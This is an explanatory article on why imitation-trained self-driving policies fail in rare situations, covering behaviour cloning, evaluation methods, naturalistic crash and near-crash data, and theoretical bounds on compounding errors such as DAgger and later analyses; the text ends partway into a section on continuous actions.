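# Long-tail failures of imitation-trained autonomous driving policies

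## How a car learns to drive by imitation, and what a long-tail failure is

A driving policy is the learned function that turns what a car senses into steering, speed or a planned path. Engineers can build one by recording how people (or an expert computer program) drive and training a neural network to imitate them. These policies can follow lanes and traffic for long stretches without trouble. Researchers worry more about the long tail, the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare, such as a flock of birds on the road, a scooter toppling over in front of the car, or an obstacle that blocks the whole road.

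*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. One policy, TransFuser++, uses camera images and lidar (laser range measurements) and follows ordinary roads well. At a blockage, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and hit it. The training examples had contained only obstacles that a car can get past.

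The car detected correctly but drove wrongly, which is more puzzling than if it had missed an obstacle. The claim that imitation-trained cars fail mostly in rare situations, which this case might suggest, is harder to establish than it looks, partly because people mean different things by it.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning applied to driving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. While a demonstrator drives, the car records an observation oᵢ, the demonstrator's action aᵢ and a navigation command cᵢ, such as "take the next right", at each moment i. In the paper's system, the observation is one camera image plus the car's own speed. The command is included because the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending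 on where the car is going.

The network π has adjustable weights θ. It receives the observation and the command and produces an action of its own. A loss function ℓ measures how far this action lies from the demonstrator's, for instance as the absolute difference between the two. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss over all N recorded moments as small as possible:

θ* = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

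Codevilla and colleagues write the sum without the factor 1/N, which makes no difference to the weights that come out best.

This objective measures only how closely the car imitates the demonstrator, not whether it avoids collisions or reaches its destination. Every recorded moment counts equally, so a second of motorway cruising weighs as much as a second of emergency braking, and the record contains far more cruising. If emergencies make up 0.03% of the recorded moments, they supply 0.03% of the terms in the sum. Codevilla and colleagues describe real driving as a few simple behaviours and a heavy tail of complex reactions to rare events. Collecting more driving data mostly adds more examples of the simple behaviours.

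Many recent policies output a short planned path instead of steering and throttle commands, and a separate controller steers the car along it. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the recorded path is only one driver's response to one situation. A loss that measures distance from that path can therefore penalize a policy for choosing a different but equally safe path.

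In simulation, the demonstrator is often a program rather than a human. It can read the simulator's internal state directly, so it can drive almost perfectly and produce examples with little effort. But it may brake for something the policy's cameras cannot yet show, and the policy then has to copy a decision without seeing the reason for it. Guan and colleagues conclude that a slightly cautious expert with realistic sensing may teach better than a flawless one.

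### End-to-end policies and object-based planners

In traditional self-driving software, one module detects objects, another predicts how they will move, a third chooses a path and a fourth controls the car. End-to-end driving replaces these modules with a single trained system that turns raw sensor data into a driving action or path.

In the narrow sense, "end-to-end" describes a network that maps camera images straight to steering. Guan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any system whose parts are all trained towards the final driving plan, even if it builds an internal map or a list of detected vehicles along the way. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, is end-to-end only in the broad sense, because it has recognisable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around the plan.

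An object-based planner receives the route and a list of already detected objects with their positions, so it only has to decide what to do. PlanT is the standard example. Behaviour cloning works for this kind of planner just as it does for an end-to-end policy, since only the form of the observation changes.

In *WOD-E2E*, a dataset paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that modular systems are easier to interpret and debug. In favour of end-to-end systems, they cite scalability and less need for people to label intermediate concepts by hand. Object-based planners also help researchers separate perception errors from decision errors. In the Fail2Drive test, PlanT 2.0 received exact object positions from the simulator, but it too failed at the blocked road, so better perception alone would not have prevented its failure.

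### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

There are two basic ways to test how well a policy drives. An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded driving and compares its output at each moment with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the car, in a simulator or on a road, and testers observe what happens.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests differ in what happens after a mistake, and only a closed-loop test shows whether the policy can recover. If a policy steers slightly too far left in an open-loop test, its score drops a little, and the next image is still the recorded one, taken from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the road from wherever the error has put the car. The demonstrations may contain few views like that, so the policy's next action may be worse.

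Open-loop tests remain popular because they are fast, cheap and easy to repeat, and they use real sensor data. But they can mislead badly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) warns, citing an early comparison of 45 models, that a good open-loop score does not necessarily mean good driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven methods to compare each method's average distance from the recorded path with its closed-loop driving score in CARLA. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant. (The seven pairs of scores printed in the paper give an even weaker correlation, about −0.14.) UniAD stayed closest to the recorded paths but had the second-worst driving score of the seven, so anyone choosing a policy by this measure could easily have chosen a poor one. Still, seven methods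 are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends on what it scores. The NAVSIM benchmark takes the path a policy plans for the next four seconds of a real recording and scores it on collisions, staying within the drivable area, progress, comfort and time to collision. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the policy plans. Across eight methods, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving. Some methods still changed rank. SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores of the eight, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which they attributed to penalties for driving too slowly.

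Closed-loop simulation also has limits, because it tests a policy only on the simulator's roads, graphics and traffic. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend supporting any claim about a policy with at least one test on real recordings and at least one in which the surroundings react to the car.

### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

Neural networks have steered vehicles since the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described a small network that drove a converted van along a 400-metre path through the woods of Carnegie Mellon University at half a metre per second. It had learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images with computed steering directions, not from a human driver. In a follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on about five minutes of human driving, after which it could drive at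 up to 20 miles per hour. He saw two weaknesses in the method: a person who drives well never shows the network how to get back to the middle of the road, and a long straight stretch makes the network forget what it has learned about curves. To address them, he shifted each camera image sideways in software, corrected the steering to match, and kept a varied store of earlier scenes. In 2016 Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, applied the same idea at NVIDIA with a far larger network and about 72 hours of human driving, using only the frames in which the driver was keeping to a lane. Their car steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. Later designs such as UniAD restored structure inside the network, and developers are now moving towards vision-language-action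 models, which combine camera images with language and produce driving actions, sometimes with a stated reason. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, and the company compresses it to roughly 2 billion for use in a car. According to a Japanese event report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), NVIDIA said these models address a weakness of earlier ones, which imitate common driving well but struggle with edge cases they have not learned. NVIDIA was describing its own product, but the diagnosis is widespread. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* by Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) lists three structural limits of imitation learning: the long tail, dependence on expert data, and drift into situations that no demonstrator met.

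### Failure ratio, failure share and harm share

A long-tail failure is a failure in a rare kind of situation. But "the policy fails in the long tail" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The failure ratio, R, is the failure rate in rare situations divided by the failure rate in routine ones. The failure share, S, is the fraction of all failures that happen in rare situations, and the harm share is the fraction of all harm that comes from those failures. A policy can have a high failure ratio but a tiny failure share, because rare situations make up so little of driving.

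The link between R and S takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let p be the fraction of driving that is rare, measured in miles, and let f be the number of failures per mile in routine driving. The rate in rare situations is then Rf. Over M miles the policy drives pM rare miles and fails pM × Rf times on them. It also drives (1 − p)M routine miles and fails (1 − p)M × f times there. Dividing the rare failures by the total, M and f cancel:

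S = pR / (pR + 1 − p)

A realistic value for p is 0.0003, or 0.03%, the frequency Xu and colleagues at Waymo report for difficult situations in their dataset. If a policy is 100 times as likely to fail on a rare mile as on a routine one, pR is 0.03 and S is 0.03 / 1.0297, or about 3%. The other 97% of failures would happen on routine miles. For half of all failures to fall in the tail, R has to equal (1 − p)/p, which is about 3,300.

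Rare situations can cause most of the harm even when they cause few of the failures. If the average rare failure does k times as much harm as the average routine one, the same formula gives the rare situations' share of harm, with Rk in place of R. With R = 100 and k = 100, a value chosen only for illustration, rare situations account for 3% of the failures and 75% of the harm.

| Failure ratio R | Failure share S (p = 0.0003) | Harm share if k = 100 |
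|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 97% |
| 3,332 | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 99.7% |

The failure ratio R has a ceiling. Suppose we count short trips instead of miles, each trip either fails or succeeds, and p is the fraction of trips that are rare. At worst, a policy fails every rare trip, so R cannot exceed 1 divided by the routine failure rate. If a policy fails one routine trip in ten, R is at most 10, and at most 0.3% of its failures can be in the tail. Its routine failure rate would have to drop below about one in 3,300 before the tail could account for half of its failures. Only a policy that is already very reliable on ordinary trips can have most of its failures in situations this rare.

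All three measures depend on what the tester counts as a failure. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues counted one whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. Codevilla and colleagues ended a run and counted it as failed if the car collided with anything above a fixed force or did not reach its goal in time. Small drifts are common on routine roads and mostly harmless, so the tail will tend to account for a smaller share of failures in a test that counts drifts than in one that counts crashes.

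They depend just as much on how one defines "rare". A situation can be rare without being dangerous, such as a car parked at an odd angle, which is usually easy to get past. Counting 1% of all driving as rare, which is a generous definition, lowers the ratio needed for an even split from about 3,300 to 99. Two people can therefore look at the same policy and the same crashes and disagree about whether its failures are concentrated in the tail, because they chose different values of p, the share of driving that counts as rare.

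## What driving records contain: how few emergencies there are to copy

The 0.03% used for "rare" in the arithmetic above comes from a search for unusual scenes that Xu and colleagues at Waymo ran on the company's driving logs. Emergencies, in which someone has to brake or swerve hard to avoid a crash, are rarer still, and many recordings of them are poor examples to copy.

### Waymo's search for rare scenes

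Xu and colleagues started with 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. Software had already labeled the other road users with their tracks and predicted movements, so the team could write rules to find scenes such as an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path. A language model that can also process images searched for scenes containing particular unusual objects. Together they picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, which is 0.03% of the total, or one mile in every 3,100.

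The true share may be higher, because the reviewers could discard false alarms but could not add scenes the search had missed. The logs also mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's software, so only part of the 2,070 miles can serve as human demonstrations.

The team sorted the scenes into 11 types: construction zones, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris (such as animals or furniture on the road), special vehicles (such as emergency vehicles), a "spotlight" group of selected scenes, and others. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest groups.

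Only some of the criteria for "rare" in this list describe emergencies, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a pedestrian whose unexpected movement forces the car to react at once. Others cover a uniformed person directing traffic, a freeway merge, an open car door on a narrow street and pulling over for an emergency vehicle. A competent driver usually handles these situations without any sudden manoeuvre.

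### Crashes and near-crashes per million miles

Naturalistic driving studies give a better count of emergencies. Researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors, then record months of everyday driving. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) covers 241 drivers, about 2,000,000 miles and more than 42,000 hours. The researchers found 761 near-crashes and 82 crashes, and the police knew about only 15 of the crashes. Any contact counted as a crash, including a wheel striking a kerb. The researchers also logged 8,295 incidents in which the driver took evasive action, but less violently than in a near-crash.

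The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) was much larger. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports that the program followed more than 3,500 drivers in six US states over about 35 million miles and recorded 2,705 near-crashes and 1,541 crashes. There was too much video to watch, so the team ran a dozen trigger algorithms over some 5.5 million trip files and checked the hits by hand (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016, *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*). An algorithm that looked for strong deceleration produced the highest percentage of genuine events.

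An update in 2017 added more than 3,000 events. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, used the updated data for four age groups, who had driven 22.3 million miles between them and had 4,818 near-crashes. Dividing each set of counts by its mileage gives these rates:

| Record | Near-crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles |
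|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study (Virginia Tech) | 380 | 41 |
| SHRP 2, all drivers, earlier count (TRB) | 77 | 44 |
| SHRP 2, four age groups, updated count (Seacrist and colleagues) | 216 | 59 |

A million miles of human driving would therefore contain about 80 to 380 near-crashes to learn from. Much of this range probably comes from differences in how thoroughly the researchers searched for near-crashes and which drivers they recorded. For instance, two of the four age groups in the last row consist of drivers under 25.

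Behaviour cloning weights driving data by time, so a near-crash counts only for the seconds it lasts. If, for illustration, each near-crash in the 100-Car study contains five seconds of evasive driving, all 761 add up to a little over an hour in 42,000 hours, or 0.0025% of the record. That is less than a tenth of Waymo's 0.03%. At that share, a policy would have to be about 40,000 times as likely to fail in a near-crash moment as in a routine one for half of its failures to occur in near-crashes. At the 100-Car rate, Bojarski and colleagues' 72 hours of training data would have contained about one near-crash.

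The SHRP 2 counts also omit some emergencies. Seacrist and colleagues point out that the triggers respond to sudden changes in the instrumented car's own motion, so nearly every near-crash in the set includes an evasive manoeuvre by its driver. If that driver noticed nothing and the other car swerved, the event probably went uncounted. Such events contain no reaction for a policy to copy, although the policy may well need to react in the same situation.

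### Good drivers seldom need to recover

At these rates, a billion miles of driving data would contain between 77,000 and 380,000 near-crashes. That is many examples, but more data from the same drivers would not raise the proportion of emergencies, and good drivers avoid most of the situations a policy would need to learn to recover from. Pomerleau had already encountered this problem with ALVINN.

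In SHRP 2, the rate of near-crashes varies with the driver's age. Seacrist and colleagues counted near-crashes in which the driver of the instrumented car was at fault, excluding minor ones involving kerbs, traffic cones or small animals. Teenagers had 185 per million miles and drivers aged 35 to 54 had 103. Most developers would prefer experienced demonstrators, which would give them about 44% fewer of these examples per mile than teenagers would.

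However, drivers with few near-crashes are not necessarily good drivers. Drivers aged 70 and over had the fewest near-crashes, 73 per million miles, but crashed about as often as the teenagers (23.1 and 23.5 times per million miles, respectively). The middle-aged drivers crashed only 3.9 times per million miles. They had roughly 25 near-crashes for every crash, compared with about eight for the teenagers and three for the oldest group.

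All of these emergencies began with human lapses, but a trained policy makes different mistakes. Few attentive drivers would keep driving into a blocked road, as TransFuser++ did in the Fail2Drive test.

### How people react in real emergencies

Drivers often react late in emergencies. Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, examined 286 events in which a driver came too close to the vehicle ahead. Eight ended in a crash. In 126 of the 286, the driver was looking away when the vehicles were ten seconds from colliding at their current closing speed. In 190, the driver was doing something besides driving. Seacrist and colleagues found such secondary tasks in 68% of near-crashes, but they did not compare these with the same people's ordinary driving, so they could not tell how much distraction was to blame.

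While the driver looked away, the car's forward camera recorded the closing gap, and the recorded action was to carry on as before. Behaviour cloning treats that action as the correct response to those images. A policy could therefore learn to brake late from drivers who had not seen the danger, even when the danger is visible in its own camera images.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict whether a driver would only brake or would also steer into another lane. Three of its six most useful variables described where the driver had been looking and for how long. A policy that receives only road images lacks this information. The ranking is tentative because it rests on about 30 cases of steering, which the team duplicated many times to balance the data.

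The great majority of drivers in these events braked. Only 31 of the 286 also steered into another lane, so at least 149 of the 180 who had a feasible escape path did not take it. Braking was usually good enough, and few drivers crashed. The study covered nearly 40 million miles, but after removing events with low speeds or unusable sensor data, the team had only these 31 examples of a driver changing lanes to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

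If a developer dropped the crashes and trained only on near-crashes, because those ended well, the examples would lean towards easier emergencies. Seacrist and colleagues found that, among distracted drivers who reacted, those who avoided a rear-end crash had more than 2.7 seconds to collision on average when they braked, while those who crashed had less. The comparison involves only 23 crashes, against 853 near-crashes.

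Researchers disagree about how often drivers fail to react at all before a crash. Sarkar and colleagues cite but reject an estimate from a national crash database that drivers made no attempt to avoid 68% of crashes. Such databases depend on witnesses and skid marks, and coders entered "unknown" for over 60% of drivers' responses. Recordings from instrumented cars show braking or steering in most crashes. Even so, *Crashing Left vs. Right* found no reaction in 26% of 96 SHRP 2 crashes on the left side of the car. In another third, the driver braked into a skid.

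Drivers who do react may do too much or too little. In test-track trials of antilock brakes, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found that drivers tended to both brake and steer, sometimes steering excessively. By contrast, *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes*, which used event-recorder data from cars that left the road, found that steering was the most common response and that evasive braking averaged only 0.41 g, or about 4 metres per second squared. However, *CMV Driving Tips*, from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, cites a 2005 study in which drivers of commercial vehicles took inadequate evasive action in only 14% of safety-critical events.

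Researchers at Waymo and the University of Leeds ran an experiment that complicates the whole idea of a "wrong" reaction. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put 64 people in a driving simulator under British rules, with traffic on the left. After about 13 uneventful minutes at 40 miles per hour, an oncoming car left its lane and moved into theirs, 5.15 seconds before the two would collide. Each person met only one of three versions, so nobody could learn from a previous emergency:

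- When the oncoming car crossed to the far side of the lane and left a gap towards the centre of the road, 19 of 21 drivers escaped.
- When it stayed near the centre line and left room beside the kerb, 20 of 21 escaped.
- When it came straight down the middle of the lane, 19 of 22 hit it.

The three drivers who escaped in the last version steered towards the centre without braking, and two of them then ran over the edge of the road while correcting their course. In hindsight, everyone should have done what these three did, but at the time nobody could know whether the oncoming car would hold its line or swing back into its own lane and close the gap. Johnson and colleagues warn that earlier researchers showed hindsight bias when they called drivers' choices in such emergencies irrational.

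A quick reaction is not always the best one. In a simulator study by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan (2019), which Johnson and colleagues review, an oncoming car always continued across the driver's lane. Drivers who swerved behind it took 3.4 seconds on average to start steering, and all of them avoided a crash. Those who swerved in the direction it was moving took 1.4 seconds and typically crashed.

Filtering demonstrations by outcome is therefore risky. A developer who kept only the successful demonstrations from the hardest version of the Leeds experiment would train on three people whose swerve worked because the other car happened to keep going. But in the other two versions, people were reliable enough that their reactions would be well worth copying.

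### Each kind of emergency is rarer still

A policy trained on a thousand examples of drivers braking behind a slowing car has learned little about how to respond to an oncoming car in its lane. The next table converts the at-fault near-crash rates that Seacrist and colleagues report for drivers aged 35 to 54 into the average distance those drivers travel per near-crash.

| Kind of near-crash | Per million miles | Miles per example |
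|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 72.5 | 14,000 |
| Intersection | 11.9 | 84,000 |
| Side-swipe | 8.0 | 125,000 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 5.1 | 196,000 |
| Road departure | 2.5 | 400,000 |
| Head-on | 0.5 | 2,000,000 |
| Animal | 0.2 | 5,000,000 |

The last two rates are rough because they are based on about three events and one event, respectively. They also exclude emergencies that someone else caused, such as a deer leaping out or an oncoming driver crossing the centre line, so the true totals must be higher. The imbalance is still clear, because about 70% of the near-crashes are of one kind, in which hard braking usually works.

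These categories are broad. The three versions of the Leeds experiment would all count as "head-on", but one required steering towards the centre of the road and another required steering towards the kerb. A pedestrian can step out by day or at night, on a dry road or a wet one, from behind a bus or in plain view. More miles add examples of each combination, but only slowly. If one pedestrian or cyclist near-crash in a hundred involved a particular combination, the drivers in the table would drive almost 20 million miles for each example of it.

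### Searching a fleet for rare clips

Companies with many cars on the road search for rare events rather than waiting for them to accumulate evenly. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. The company concedes in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) that most of this material shows ordinary driving and that collecting more of it brings diminishing returns.

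Its search tool, Meteor, starts from a failure, such as an obstacle that the system did not detect. It proposes a cause, such as the system underrating small, low objects that blend into the road, then searches the recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, Meteor selects examples for training. The announcement describes the tool's intended function but gives no measurements of how well it works. Tesla publishes less detail, but its *Data Provision Disclosure* lists "Fleet Learning video clips" of several megabytes each among the data from its products.

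Mobileye looks for failures that recur and excludes "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that are unlikely to repeat. The company writes that even a recurring edge case may exist in only a handful of examples, so it also generates synthetic ones.

Mining can turn one example into many, but it needs a starting point. Waymo's rules described types of scene that its engineers had already thought of, the SHRP 2 triggers needed a sudden change in a car's motion, and Meteor needs a failure that has already happened. For a case like the fully blocked road in Fail2Drive, a developer would have to think of searching for cars that stop and wait, or learn of the gap when a policy drives into the obstacle. Mined clips also include the drivers' mistakes, so a clip of a driver braking late is another example of braking late.

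## Theory: what a low average error does and does not guarantee

Behaviour cloning minimises average error over the driving record, and emergencies make up so little of that record that they barely affect the average. Simple arithmetic shows how large the errors in emergencies can be while the average stays low. It is harder to predict what happens once the policy drives and its own mistakes change what it sees next. Researchers have been proving theorems about this since 2010, and some of the results seem at first to contradict each other.

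### How much error an average can hide

Let e be a policy's average error, for instance the fraction of recorded moments at which its action differs from the demonstrator's. Let p be the fraction of moments that are rare. The average is a weighted sum of the error in rare moments and the error in routine ones:

e = p × e_rare + (1 − p) × e_routine

Neither part can be negative, so p × e_rare can be at most e. Dividing by p gives

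e_rare ≤ e / p

With p = 0.0003, the figure from Waymo's logs, a policy that is wrong in every rare moment and right everywhere else has an average error of 0.0003, so it agrees with the demonstrator 99.97% of the time. Agreement would have to reach 99.997% for the average alone to guarantee that a policy gets at least nine out of ten rare moments right.

The inequality also applies to distances. If a policy's planned path lies 1 centimetre from the recorded path on average, its average distance in rare moments could be as much as 33 metres. An ordinary test set might not reveal this, because 10,000 randomly chosen moments contain only about three rare ones.

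The weighting argument only sets an upper limit on the error rate in rare situations. A policy with 99.97% agreement could also be right in every rare situation and make all its mistakes during routine driving. The argument therefore shows only that errors could be concentrated in the tail, and doesn't establish that they are.

Still, some features of behaviour cloning make it likely that failures will concentrate in rare situations. Eliminating a total failure in rare moments lowers the average error by 0.0003, the same as reducing the routine error from 1% to 0.97%, so training does not favour fixing the rare failure. The loss also does not account for how dangerous an error is, so braking half a second late adds the same amount on the approach to a distant red light as it does behind a truck that has stopped abruptly. Finally, a network with only a handful of examples of a situation may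 fit them without learning anything that generalises to new ones.

Training on common situations can, however, help a policy handle rare ones that share their structure. A stopped car and a fallen refrigerator call for much the same response. If the network represents both as something solid in the lane, thousands of ordinary stops also train it to handle the refrigerator. Similarly, a policy might handle many rear-end near-crashes by braking as it normally does, but harder.

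But shared structure can also hurt. At the fully blocked road in Fail2Drive, what policies had learned about obstacles from the training examples was wrong. Whether errors gather in the tail therefore depends a good deal on whether the right action in a rare situation follows a common pattern or departs from it, and the average error does not show which is the case.

### Errors that feed on themselves

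So far e has measured errors on the demonstrator's own drives, as in an open-loop test. In closed loop, one mistake can lead to others. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

To see why, divide a drive into T decisions, and let each one cost something between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is out of its lane. The argument then runs as follows:

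1. Until the policy first disagrees with the demonstrator, the car is exactly where the demonstrator would have taken it. The chance that the first disagreement comes at a given step is therefore no larger than the policy's error on the demonstrations at that step.
2. After the first disagreement, the car may be somewhere the demonstrations do not cover. Nothing in the training limits how badly the policy does there, so the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total.
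3. The errors at the T steps add up to Te. Multiplying this by the worst-case cost of T gives T²e.

If J stands for the expected total cost of a drive, the result is

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²e

Suppose a policy makes five decisions a second and has an error of 0.0001, or 99.99% agreement. The next table shows how many mistakes it would make if its errors had no effect on later steps, and how many it could make in the worst case under the bound.

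| Length of drive | Decisions (T) | Mistakes without feedback (Te) | Worst-case extra cost (T²e) | Worst case as share of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 0.03 | 9 | 3% |
| 2 minutes | 600 | 0.06 | 36 | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 0.3 | 900 | 30% |

Beyond about 33 minutes, the worst case exceeds the length of the drive and the bound no longer limits anything.

Some problems do produce errors on the scale of this bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program trains on correct sequences, but in use it relies on its own previous output, so one wrong output makes the following ones wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first. For 300 steps and an error rate of 0.0001,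 the paper's formula gives about 4.4 mistakes on average, roughly half the bound and nearly 150 times the 0.03 expected without this feedback.

Small errors often do less harm in driving, because a car 10 centimetres off its line still has almost the same view of the road. How much less depends on whether the policy steers back to the line. Pomerleau used shifted images to try to teach this correction.

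Compounding errors also make it harder to classify failures as routine or rare. For example, a policy might drift on an empty, straight road until it faces the verge at an odd angle and drives into a ditch. One tester might call this failure routine because the road was ordinary, while another might call it rare because almost no demonstrator had been at that angle to the road. The two would then report different shares of routine and rare failures for the same policy.

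### How DAgger asks the expert

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Its purpose is to collect expert actions for the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner drives. At each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there. In some versions, the expert also takes control part of the time, especially in early rounds.
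3. The new states and expert actions join the old data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee for the resulting policy, leaving out a constant, is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTe′

Here e′ is the error on states the learners themselves visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. As long as u stays small, the cost grows in proportion to T rather than to its square. If the expert can always undo a wrong action within about a second, u is roughly 5 at five decisions a second. The worst case for the ten-minute drive then falls from 900 to 1.5 if e′ is also 0.0001, but e′ may well be larger because the learner has to fit more varied states. The proof also relies on a convexity condition that deep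 networks do not meet.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off at any point. A linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a small version of the game image. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell after fifteen.

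In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the policy that had only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. The policies that trained on their own mistakes learned to get unstuck.

However, the guarantee is weakest in emergencies. The expert can easily correct a bad steering command on an empty road, but a wrong action half a second before an impact may be impossible to undo. Then u approaches T, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also collects expert actions only for situations that arise while the learner drives. If no road is ever fully blocked during those drives, DAgger collects no expert actions for that situation.

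### When the quadratic penalty disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic bound does not prove that plain behaviour cloning is inherently worse than methods that consult an expert. Many researchers had taken the bound as proof of this for more than a decade. The paper analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more when it gives the demonstrator's action a lower probability. Language models are trained to predict text with the same loss.

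Their main result assumes a deterministic expert, meaning one who always acts the same way in the same state, and a network that can represent the expert's policy exactly. Let n be the number of demonstrated drives, K the number of candidate policies and W the largest total reward that a drive can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy then falls short of the expert by at most

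8W × ln(2K/δ) / n

The length of the drive does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 14,000 demonstrated drives, the shortfall is at most 1% of W, whether each drive has 300 decisions or 30,000. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so these numbers only illustrate the form of the bound. If each step earns up to 1, then W equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, compared with T² in the older analysis.

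Foster and colleagues' proof is about whole drives instead of single steps. With a deterministic expert, a drive by the policy and a drive by the expert are identical up to the first disagreement. The chance that the two disagree at some point in a drive is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so a whole-drive error rate measured on the expert's drives also applies to the policy's own drives. Ross and Bagnell's inequality is still true, but the older analysis missed that, under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the chance of any disagreement in a whole drive shrinks quickly as demonstrations accumulate. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert did not get worse as the task got longer.

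Human drivers don't always act the same way in the same situation, and when an expert varies like this, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² in the worst case. The penalty depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. If a driver sometimes passes a parked van with 1.0 metre to spare and sometimes with 1.2, the outcome is the same and the penalty is small. In the Leeds experiment, where drivers met an oncoming car in their own lane, the direction they chose could decide whether they crashed.

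The assumption that the network can represent the expert matters even more. When it fails, some available policy may still come close to the expert over whole drives, but training with the logarithmic loss can produce one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows with T (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*). Every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including methods that consult the expert during training. The paper also proves that a better method exists, but that method takes too much computation to be practical.

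Driving policies often violate the assumption, because the demonstrator may know things that the policy cannot see. A simulator's expert program may have such knowledge, and so may a human driver, who might remember a child who has just disappeared behind a bus. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with simulated walking robots. The experts saw the robot's full internal state, while the imitators saw only a few recent observations. As the team added more random noise to the robots' motors, imitation performed worse relative to reinforcement learning without access to the full state. Imitators sometimes did better when they copied experts that had trained with extra noise.

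Researchers also disagree about how to measure the expert's work. Foster and colleagues counted whole drives and proved that, by this measure, consulting the expert brings no general advantage for policies that use the same network at every step. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted single labelled states. They modified DAgger to ask the expert about only one state from each of the learner's drives and proved that it needs fewer labels than behaviour cloning, again provided that an expert could recover from a mistake with little loss. If a drive can earn 1,000 points and one mistake loses at most 10, their method has the better guarantee as long as a queried label costs much less than 100 times as much as a recorded one. In tests on four simulated robots, the method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

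### Why a steering angle is harder to copy than a word

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles. This seems to contradict the result by Foster and colleagues. They constructed problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's data small, but its error when acting for T steps is larger by a factor of at least about 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and over 2 million for 300.

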